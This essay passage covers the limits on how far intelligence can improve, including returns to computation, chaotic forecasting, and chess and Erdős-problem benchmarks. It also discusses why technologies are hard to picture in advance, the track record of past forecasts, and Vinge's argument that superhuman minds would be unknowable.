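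Landauer's bound therefore shows how much room physics leaves for improvement, but not how much of it engineers will use or what program to run. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Brain efficiency*, the post's author guessed that existing graphics chips could already run brain-sized networks on about a kilowatt each, if only researchers knew the brain's algorithms. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each network would cost about ten cents an hour. If he is even roughly right, energy isn't what keeps present machines below human level.

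### What more computation buys

Several critics argue that extra computation or intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress, as he sees it, has stayed roughly steady. He also argued that a person's intelligence depends on the surrounding civilisation at least as much as on the brain, and that most people with exceptionally high IQs never solve a famous problem.

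In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cited economists' finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also cited evidence that performance in fields such as chess and weather prediction rises by roughly the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor.

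In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an extreme version of this view, which he calls the intelligence fizzle. In this scenario, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself improves by only log(w). A million units of work yield an improvement of 13.8. If the AI adds those 13.8 units to the original million and tries again, it gets about 0.00001 more. Millions of von Neumanns would then accomplish little more than one, and faster chips would achieve so little that nobody would pay for new chip factories. That last prediction has failed badly, since AI companies' revenue has multiplied and they spend much of it on chips.

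Yudkowsky's case for large returns relies on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, so evolution apparently didn't need exponentially more effort for each gain in ability. In answer to Chollet's point about science, he argues that scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to make their own neurons faster or more numerous. An AI could do the equivalent, so it may improve faster than the history of science would suggest. Yudkowsky admits that his account of evolution is greatly oversimplified. Evolution also improved brains without having to understand them, whereas an AI might find each redesign of itself harder than the last.

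Whether returns diminish turns out to matter less than how quickly they do. Suppose that AI researchers double the efficiency of their software in 12 months. The same chips can now do twice as much research. If the next doubling needs d times as much work as the last, it takes d/2 times as long:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (d) | Second doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|
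| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 33 years |

Returns diminish in all three rows, yet a thousandfold gain takes less than four years in the first and a generation in the last. This makes Thorstad's chip figures look less discouraging. An 18-fold rise in researchers over four decades, with a doubling about every two years, means that each doubling needed only about 16 per cent more researchers than the last. Human research effort barely grew fast enough, but AI research effort could easily grow faster. Thorstad's better argument concerns bottlenecks that this comparison leaves out, since factories and experiments don't double just because the number of researchers does.

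The doublings also can't go on for ever, because only a finite number of programs will run on a given set of chips, and one of them is the best. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats better software as one of several feedback loops, so progress could continue with better chips after the software stalled. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden are about 60 per cent confident that a self-sustaining burst of software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into a much shorter time, which would be dramatic but far short of unlimited intelligence.

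### When being smarter hardly helps

Weather forecasting shows how a problem itself can limit what intelligence achieves. Small errors in the measurements that a forecast starts from grow as the forecast runs. Suppose they double every two days. If someone makes the measurements ten times more accurate, the error takes longer to reach the size at which the forecast becomes useless, and the extra time is

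2 days × log₂(10) = 6.6 days

So making the measurements ten times more accurate extends the forecast by less than a week. Extending it by 30 days would require measurements about 33,000 times more accurate. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. A superhuman forecaster could get more out of the available data, but could not make up for missing measurements.

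She might have other ways to deal with the weather. Someone who can't predict a storm a month ahead can still design houses that survive one. A limit on one method puts the goal out of reach only if no other method would work, and finding other methods is a large part of what intelligence is for.

Experiments set a similar limit. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether a shortage of extremely capable workers is what holds back radical technology. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designers are. But more intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better judgement raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, a company would need to test an average of two candidates for each approved drug instead of ten.

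### How far machines have passed people

In chess, machines are far beyond the best humans. The rating system predicts a player's average score per game from how far the opponent is ahead in rating points, d:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, while the best engines are rated around 3600. Engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so the two scales don't match exactly, but a gap of 700 points would give Carlsen fewer than two points from a hundred games. In Go, the program AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing millions of games against itself, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

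The formula also shows why diminishing returns can mislead, since steady, modest gains in rating can add up to near-total victory. If each doubling of computing power adds only 50 rating points, ten doublings add 500, and the stronger side then takes about 95 per cent of the points in their games.

A program that plays far better than people can still have a weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by surrounding its stones in a way it did not detect. Another program had found this tactic by playing over a million games against the leading program.

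Board games suit machines unusually well because the rules are fixed, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can easily play millions of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real tasks resemble chess in these respects. They think people already perform close to the best possible level at many things, because the remaining errors come from chance rather than slow thinking. A sensible child would draw every game of noughts and crosses against a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

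Later evidence on persuasion counts against their prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Trained humans were evidently not at the limit of persuasion, but the study doesn't show how high that limit is. If a canvasser persuaded two people in a hundred and an AI persuaded six, the AI would be three times as effective and would still fail with 94. The findings also don't quite refute the prediction, since giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

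Mathematics is a better test of how far machines can go, because its open problems have no known answer for a model to copy. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The model did far worse on open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or made popular. Bloom, who keeps the catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

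With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of them, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is never below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

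Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The number is impressive for two months, but it isn't a success rate because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, companies tend to announce what their models solve without disclosing how many problems they tried or how much they spent.

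The test may also underestimate the models, because a model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in the year, its argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Claims made outside such tests need more care. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Astra's results on ten other problems this August were new, and Bloom called them "big news", but none had been peer reviewed yet.

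Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve most of these problems, and few people, if any, could solve even one in 72 hours. So although a score of 3 per cent looks low next to the results in chess, Astra may already be ahead of every individual human on this narrow task, while remaining far from what is possible. The benchmark supplies the questions, so it does not test the ability to come up with them, which many researchers find the hardest part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for the questions he asked as for the theorems he proved.

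### Which limits bind which route

Some limits apply to biological brains, some to machines and some to any mind. A brain emulation would have the same hardware limits as a machine, although it would begin with a human design.

| Limit | Applies to | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow neurons | Biological IA | Firm for speed |
| Skull size and a 20-watt supply | Biological IA | Real, but the room left for better quality is unknown |
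| Genetic effects that stop adding up | Biological IA | Certain to exist, at an unknown level |
| What the person adds to a machine's work | IA through tools and interfaces | Differs by task, and shrinks as the machine improves |
| Chips and electricity | AI | Firm today, but companies keep raising it |
| Too few tasks with checkable answers | AI, mainly | Disputed |
| Landauer's bound and the speed of light | Both | Well established, but remote for present machines |
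| Errors that grow, as in weather | Both | Firm for some problems, unknown for most |
| Slow experiments | Both | Firm for each experiment, unclear for progress overall |
| Diminishing returns to research | Both | They exist, but their steepness is very uncertain |

Algernon's law doesn't belong in the table, because it concerns hidden drawbacks and sets no upper limit. How far genetic changes could raise intelligence is especially uncertain. Breeding has shown that selection can move a trait far beyond its starting range, but not where intelligence would stop rising. People far more capable than anyone alive could still be well below the limit for a human brain.

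They would still think at roughly human speed, and each would need a separate upbringing. If a machine ever matched the best possible biological mind, its owner could run it faster or make a thousand copies, so AI probably has the higher ceiling. But AI may not be ahead in quality of thought at every stage on the way up. Benson-Tilsen, for instance, doubts whether present models can form good new concepts.

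Tools and interfaces themselves have no such limit, because engineers can keep improving the machine. A person with an excellent AI system could in principle achieve whatever the system can. But for the pair to achieve more than the system alone, she would have to keep finding mistakes it misses or useful questions it wouldn't generate. Chess players can mostly no longer do either with chess engines.

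## Why technologies are hard to picture before they exist

Someone can accept that a machine might compute a million times as fast as a brain and still have no picture of what it would do all day, or of what it would be like to live near one. Intelligence isn't unusual in this respect. Most technologies were hard to picture before they existed, and people who tried often got some parts right and missed others completely. It helps to separate four things that a person may or may not conceive in advance:

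- function, or what the technology does
- mechanism, or how it works
- effects, or what it changes in society
- experience, or what living with it is like

A Londoner in 1850 could easily have wished for a box that carried her voice to a cousin in Leeds. She would have imagined the telephone's function but not its mechanism, and she probably would not have thought of call centres or the dread of a phone ringing at three in the morning. A concrete conception of a technology includes at least its mechanism and its effects, whereas the phrase "superhuman intelligence" describes only a function.

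### Whether anyone can predict an invention

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. He was attacking theories, such as Marx's, that claim to foresee the stages of history. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he offered a short proof, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
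2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper argued on logical grounds that we cannot predict future discoveries. If we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He thought this applied to any predictor, human or machine, because it would have to do the work that leads to a discovery in order to predict it, and by then the discovery would no longer lie in the future.

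Alasdair MacIntyre retold the argument as a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so his prediction that somebody will invent it later can't come true.

People can predict what a technology will do even when they can't predict in full how it will work. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to read the whole human genome by 2005, although no existing machine could do it at the price they had in mind. They finished in 2003. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, was roughly right when he predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, though he didn't know how engineers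 would manage it.

People can also forecast a technology's effects without knowing its mechanism if several mechanisms would have the same effects. Cheap electric light was going to change evenings whichever type of lamp succeeded. Vinge relied on this reasoning when he offered four routes to one event, though the four might have different effects. Popper himself allowed for some prediction in the social sciences, provided that it said only what would happen under certain conditions.

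### Designs that nobody can build yet

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed exploratory engineering, a method for studying machines long before anyone can make them. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010), its designs lead only to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, not to a product as in ordinary engineering. The engineer uses established physics, picks parts whose behaviour she can calculate, leaves wide margins for error, and asks whether at least one design would work. She doesn't have to find the best design or the one that people will eventually build.

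Spaceflight is a good example from before the method had a name. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass once the fuel has gone)

Half a century before a rocket escaped from the Earth, anyone who trusted the rocket equation could know that it was possible. Escape takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second, and kerosene burning in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3. The rocket must therefore weigh e^(11.2/3), or about 42 times, as much at launch as when its fuel is spent, and somewhat more to allow for air resistance and the slow climb against gravity. A single set of fuel tanks could hardly be light enough for that. But if engineers stack three rockets and drop each one when it is empty, each stage needs a ratio of only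 about 3.5.

Many scientists didn't do the calculation, or did it badly. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected their mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In 1926, for example, Professor A. W. Bickerton declared a Moon shot basically impossible because nitroglycerine holds only a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight out of the Earth's gravity. But a rocket doesn't have to lift all its fuel that far, because it can burn nearly all of it close to the ground. A Soviet rocket reached the Moon 33 years later. A website reposted two chapters of Clarke's book in 2017 as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future*.

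The history of the computer suggests that MacIntyre's story makes invention look too easy. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in great detail in the 1830s, but he never finished it, and nobody had a working computer for another century. Clarke blamed the crude machine tools of the time. London's Science Museum has since built one of Babbage's simpler calculators to tolerances that his contemporaries could have met, so a lack of money and patience probably mattered too.

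Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, machines with gears and bearings made of precisely placed atoms. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a book he co-wrote, claims that people could have conceived and analysed it with the science of forty years earlier. It says they didn't do so because mechanical engineers don't design molecules and molecular scientists seldom design machines. This explanation is believable, and it doesn't depend on the idea being difficult.

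Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular assembler Drexler described, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that chemistry would prevent it from working. An assembler would depend on many chemical reactions that nobody had tried, whereas rockets relied on well-tested mechanics. An exploratory design becomes less reliable the more possible failures its author overlooks.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) rejects some critics' objection that designing what nobody can yet build won't speed anything up. It calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology advances on its own schedule whatever people do. Goddard and the German rocket engineers did build towards a goal that theory had shown to be possible. But exploratory engineering describes only what a technology would do and roughly how it would work, and tells us very little about its effects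 or how people would experience it. Nothing in Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation suggests that the most familiar product of spaceflight would be phone maps that show drivers where they are.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

A failure of nerve, in Clarke's sense, happens when someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. His examples include J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer who calculated in 1941 that carrying one pound to the Moon and back would require a million-ton rocket. The correct figure for the rockets of the early 1960s was about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was right, but he assumed a wasteful path and such slow acceleration that the rocket would use most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity.

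A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster reasons correctly from what is known, but the vital fact is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists were identifying elements in the Sun from the colours missing from its light. Arthur C. Clarke didn't blame Comte, since nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. He thought Archimedes or Leonardo would soon have understood a helicopter but been baffled by a television, because they had no idea of an electron. They would still have understood what the television was for.

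Arthur C. Clarke concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. His examples can't establish this, because he chose scientists who had been wrong. Many scientists have also correctly dismissed perpetual motion. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared a large set of American predictions with what happened and found that forecasts of no change were about as accurate as forecasts of change. Experts were hardly more accurate than non-experts at either kind of forecast.

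Kevin Kelly's blog, *The Technium*, attributes an even stronger claim to Clarke, that any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one will be unbelievable. People with wild predictions could cite this in their defense, but plenty of unbelievable predictions have also been wrong, including several discussed in the next few pages.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has a more careful argument about what scientists fail to imagine. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he pointed out that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could ever be sure that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Stanford's argument runs roughly like this:

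1. Ruling out rivals is a reliable method only if scientists have probably thought of all the serious ones.
2. In the past they repeatedly hadn't. Later scientists accepted theories that fitted the old evidence about as well, but that nobody had conceived at the time.
3. Scientists today are probably in the same position, at least in fundamental theory.

Darwin, for instance, assumed that each part of a parent's body must send particles to the offspring. He doesn't seem to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

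Several philosophers have objected to Stanford's argument. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016), replied that philosophers have a similar record of failing to conceive objections, so by the same reasoning nobody should believe Stanford's own position. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that nobody has defined which unconceived alternatives are relevant. Chakravartty (2016) thinks we can escape the problem by trusting only the best-supported parts of a scientific theory. This last reply matters for technology because a forecaster can rely on the conservation of energy, which has outlived several theories of matter, with much more confidence than on a list of known energy sources.

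Applied to technology, Stanford's point is that ruling out every method anyone has thought of doesn't show that a thing can't be done. A project may also fail because of an obstacle nobody thought of, so the argument is a reason to be less certain about predictions in either direction, rather than more optimistic.

### Atomic energy, 1914 to 1945

In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described atomic engines and "atomic bombs", which airmen drop by hand over the side of an aeroplane. He knew from the chemist Frederick Soddy's work on radium that atoms hold enormous energy. Wells described what the technology would do three decades early, but he mostly invented how it would work. In the novel, a scientist learns in 1933 how to make atoms break down on demand, and the bombs keep exploding for years.

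Wells had mixed success in predicting the effects of atomic energy. He expected cheap atomic power to throw huge numbers of people out of work, which it didn't. He also expected a war in the 1950s to destroy the world's great cities and frighten the survivors into forming a world government. Instead, the United States used two bombs, and several countries then built tens of thousands more without using them in war. He didn't foresee anything like the Cold War, when people went to work and raised children for forty years with missiles always ready to launch.

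In September 1933 newspapers reported Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing protons at nuclei, but nearly all missed, and the machine used far more energy than the few hits released.

The report annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. He realised that a neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If an atom of some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another atom, and the number would double at every step. About 80 doublings are enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, and he lost years on beryllium and indium. Two chemists in Berlin split uranium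 at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction in 1942.

Clarke counted this as a failure of imagination and wrote that no scientist could have predicted the chain reaction. Szilard nearly did, five years before anyone knew about fission. He had worked out most of the mechanism but had not identified uranium as the element that would sustain it. He had read Wells's novel the year before, which was partly why he tried to keep his patent secret. Wells had given him an idea of what the technology would do and some of its effects, and Szilard supplied the physics himself.

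### The memex

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed America's wartime research, published an article called "As We May Think" about a desk he named the memex. It would hold a person's books, letters and records on microfilm and show them on screens. The owner could link any two items so that one called up the other, and build long trails of linked items. Bush imagined someone studying why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades, saving his trail, and giving a copy to a friend years later.

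The memex's function was very close to one part of what people now do with computers, but Bush got the mechanism wrong, basing it on film, levers and photography. Most of what he missed follows from that. A film library can't run programs, so the memex did one job, whereas a computer can do whatever somebody writes software for. Sharing a trail meant copying film and handing it over, so there was no network. Bush's users were lawyers, doctors, chemists and historians, and he didn't picture them playing games, arguing with strangers or shopping. He expected them to feel relief at finally being able to find things, and didn't foresee that the machine might interrupt them every few minutes.

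Bush also shows that foresight in one field doesn't always carry over to another. In December of the same year, according to Clarke, he advised a Senate committee to leave intercontinental missiles out of its thinking for a very long time, but the Soviet Union flew one twelve years later.

The memex article influenced the technology it described, because Engelbart read it as a young Navy technician and later built some of the tools that made linked documents practical. Wells influenced Szilard in much the same way. A forecast that helps cause what it predicts is useful, but its success is weaker evidence that people can predict the future.

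### How well forecasts have done

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts judged each forecast for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). They used a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower.

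About 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts passed. The best included business computers everywhere and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. Among the worst were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also gave a shorter list of less likely innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83 per cent. Muehlhauser therefore infers that they gave each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent, which would make them hugely overconfident.

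Albright found that about 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. By 1967, computers had already been getting steadily more capable and cheaper, and forecasters could simply extend that trend. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds that anyone who had extended the trends in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened.

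Arb Research, a small research firm, examined predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favor people whose predictions had come true. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and had contractors score the predictions it found. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Subtracting the predictions about what technology could do from the total leaves those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The percentages below ignore ambiguous cases.

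| Writer | Correct on what technology could do | Correct on its interaction with economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three predicted the functions of technologies more accurately than their effects. Wise likewise found that the American predictions from 1890 to 1940 were significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and scoring required judgement, but two independent studies of different people found the same pattern.

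It is harder to decide whether these records are good. Karnofsky thinks that roughly half right is respectable for offhand guesses, though he finds Heinlein's record really bad. Of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions with a clear outcome, one came true. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the software engineer Dan Luu scored a number of futurists and reached a much less favorable view. He writes that Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

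Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why such disagreements are hard to settle. Some old forecasts are easy to check, like one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when it reached about 370. But one from 1964 expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities and had little incentive to be accurate. Their predictions varied so much in difficulty that a high score may only mean the predictions were easy.

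Recent forecasts about AI avoid some of these problems because they name a benchmark, a date and a probability. They have mostly underestimated what AI could do. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022. They expected about 13 per cent, and the actual best score was 50 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people with excellent forecasting records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating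 progress.

Forecasts have sometimes overestimated AI's effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, predicting that machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Software now reads many kinds of scan very well, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. One example can't establish a pattern, but this one fits the older records, in which people predicted what a technology would be able to do more accurately than the effects it would have.

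### Why imagination falls short

Psychologists have found several habits of mind that would produce records like these. One is that people build imagined scenes out of remembered ones. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his colleagues asked five patients with severe amnesia to imagine new experiences, such as lying on a tropical beach. Four could produce only scattered fragments. The patients had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, and imagination seems to depend on it too.

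People with healthy memories recombine what they know even when they are trying not to. When the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students in 1994 to draw animals from a planet very unlike Earth, most drew creatures with eyes, legs and two matching sides. Bush's memex similarly combined a desk, a camera, a filing cabinet and a telephone exchange. Inventions are often new arrangements of old parts, so recombining what we know can help us picture them, but it fails when the important part doesn't exist yet.

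People also seem to think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to describe ordinary activities happening either tomorrow or next year. Students thinking about next year were more likely to describe reading a book as broadening their horizons, while those thinking about tomorrow mentioned things like turning pages. Later reviews found signs that journals had favoured positive results in this field, so the effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. If the effect is real, it would help explain why people can easily say what a future technology is for but struggle to describe an ordinary day with it.

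A third habit, which does more damage to forecasts, is assuming that strange things are unlikely. The economist Thomas Schelling complained that military planners before Pearl Harbor tended "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling students about a disease supposedly spreading on campus and asking them to imagine catching it. Some read about symptoms easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who had struggled to imagine the disease thought they were less likely to catch it, although the symptoms had nothing to do with the risk.

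The opposite mistake is to believe a story because it is vivid. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though the longer story can't be more likely than one part of it. A scenario of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 per cent chance of happening in full. Picturing a technology in detail helps people find out what it might involve, but being able to picture it is not evidence that it will arrive.

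What something is like to experience may be the hardest part of it to imagine, even if it already exists. In a 2009 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date. Their predictions were much more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed a date with the same man than when they had his photograph and profile. Asking somebody who has tried something is the simplest way to learn what it is like, but nobody has tried a technology that doesn't exist yet.

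### What people can picture of each route

The three main proposals for greater minds differ a great deal in how much of them anyone can conceive now.

| | Embryo selection | Brain emulation | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Clear, with estimates in IQ points | Clear: one person's mind as software | Clear only by comparison with people |
| Mechanism | Known | Known in outline, with large gaps | Training is known, but not how the result reasons |
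| Effects | Small at first, and fairly easy to guess | Detailed scenarios, all untested | Very uncertain |
| Experience | Probably like other childhoods | Unknown | Partly familiar from weaker systems |

Embryo selection is the only one of the three that people can picture fairly concretely, because they can compare it with IVF clinics, school admissions and genetic tests. The hardest part to picture may be growing up with parents who chose you from a ranked list, and the few children who could describe that are still very young. The stronger genetic methods are harder to picture because they might produce people unlike anyone alive.

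Emulation resembles atomic energy in 1934. Researchers can describe the steps, but they don't know the rules that connect a brain's structure to its activity. The effects of emulation are surprisingly easy to think about, because an emulation would begin as a person. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argued that if employers could copy workers cheaply, wages would fall towards the cost of running the hardware. This follows from what emulations could do and ordinary economics, without any neuroscience. But Hanson also described the emulations' cities, friendships and habits, and a forecast with that many parts is very unlikely to be right in all of them. Most people can imagine the experience of having a great deal of time to think, but it is much harder to imagine waking up and learning that you are one of thousands of copies.

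Developers could plausibly build a superhuman AI and still lack a concrete conception of it. They know exactly how they trained today's working systems, but can explain only a little of how those systems reach their answers. Szilard, by contrast, had a mechanism before he had a working material. A superhuman AI would also be more intelligent than anyone trying to picture it, an obstacle that neither rockets nor microfilm presented.

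What such a machine would do is also less clear than it seems. When asked, people usually mention curing cancer, proving theorems or designing better power stations, all of which humans already try to do. Bush likewise imagined lawyers and historians using the memex for work they already did, and most of the uses he left out were ones that nobody in 1945 had thought of wanting.

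## What a mind can know about a greater mind

Bush couldn't picture most of what people would do with computers, but those people were no more intelligent than he was. In the 1960s, after the science-fiction magazine *Analog* bought his story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, Vinge proposed a sequel in which a human being gets the same treatment. The editor, John W. Campbell, replied that Vinge couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else. An author can easily invent a character who is richer or stronger than he is, but he has to come up with a cleverer character's ideas himself. He can compensate a little by spending a month on something his character works out in a second.

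### The opaque wall as an argument

Vinge supported his "opaque wall" mainly with an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected the next step to be just as large. Yudkowsky later stated the underlying reasoning more directly, and it comes to something like this:

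1. To predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will choose, you would have to work out the choice yourself, so you would have to be at least as intelligent.
2. After the post-human transition, the choices of more intelligent agents will largely decide what happens.
3. So nobody today can predict what will happen after it.

The first premise resembles Popper's point that predicting a discovery means making it. The premise has exceptions, because some choices are obvious. For example, a beginner can predict a chess champion's move when only one move is legal.

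The bigger problem is that the premises concern only exact choices, while the conclusion covers everything that follows from those choices. A patient who doesn't know where the surgeon will cut can still predict that he will wake up with his appendix removed.

### Hanson's symposium

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the discussion continued on a mailing list for two weeks. Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. These critics mostly accepted that it was possible and disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

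Hanson objected to the comparison of humans facing posthumans with goldfish facing humans. Goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly, but people can and already know a good deal about minds in general, so he saw no reason why someone couldn't explain a new kind of mind to them. He expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than end abruptly at some point.

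Bostrom pointed out that "unpredictable" is a much stronger claim than "unknown", because it means nobody could find out. He thought the best way to predict a world run by a superintelligence would be to look at the values its makers had given it, since a superintelligence would be very good at getting what it valued. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that scientists can establish what no technology will ever do, even when they can't say what technologies there will be.

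On the mailing list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed whether even insects are as ignorant of us as the analogy assumes. Hal Finney, a programmer, noted that butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and that lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from living with humans. Evolution has given these insects a crude model of the world, with which they can predict the few things about people that matter to them. We might likewise be able to predict a few things about posthumans that matter to us.

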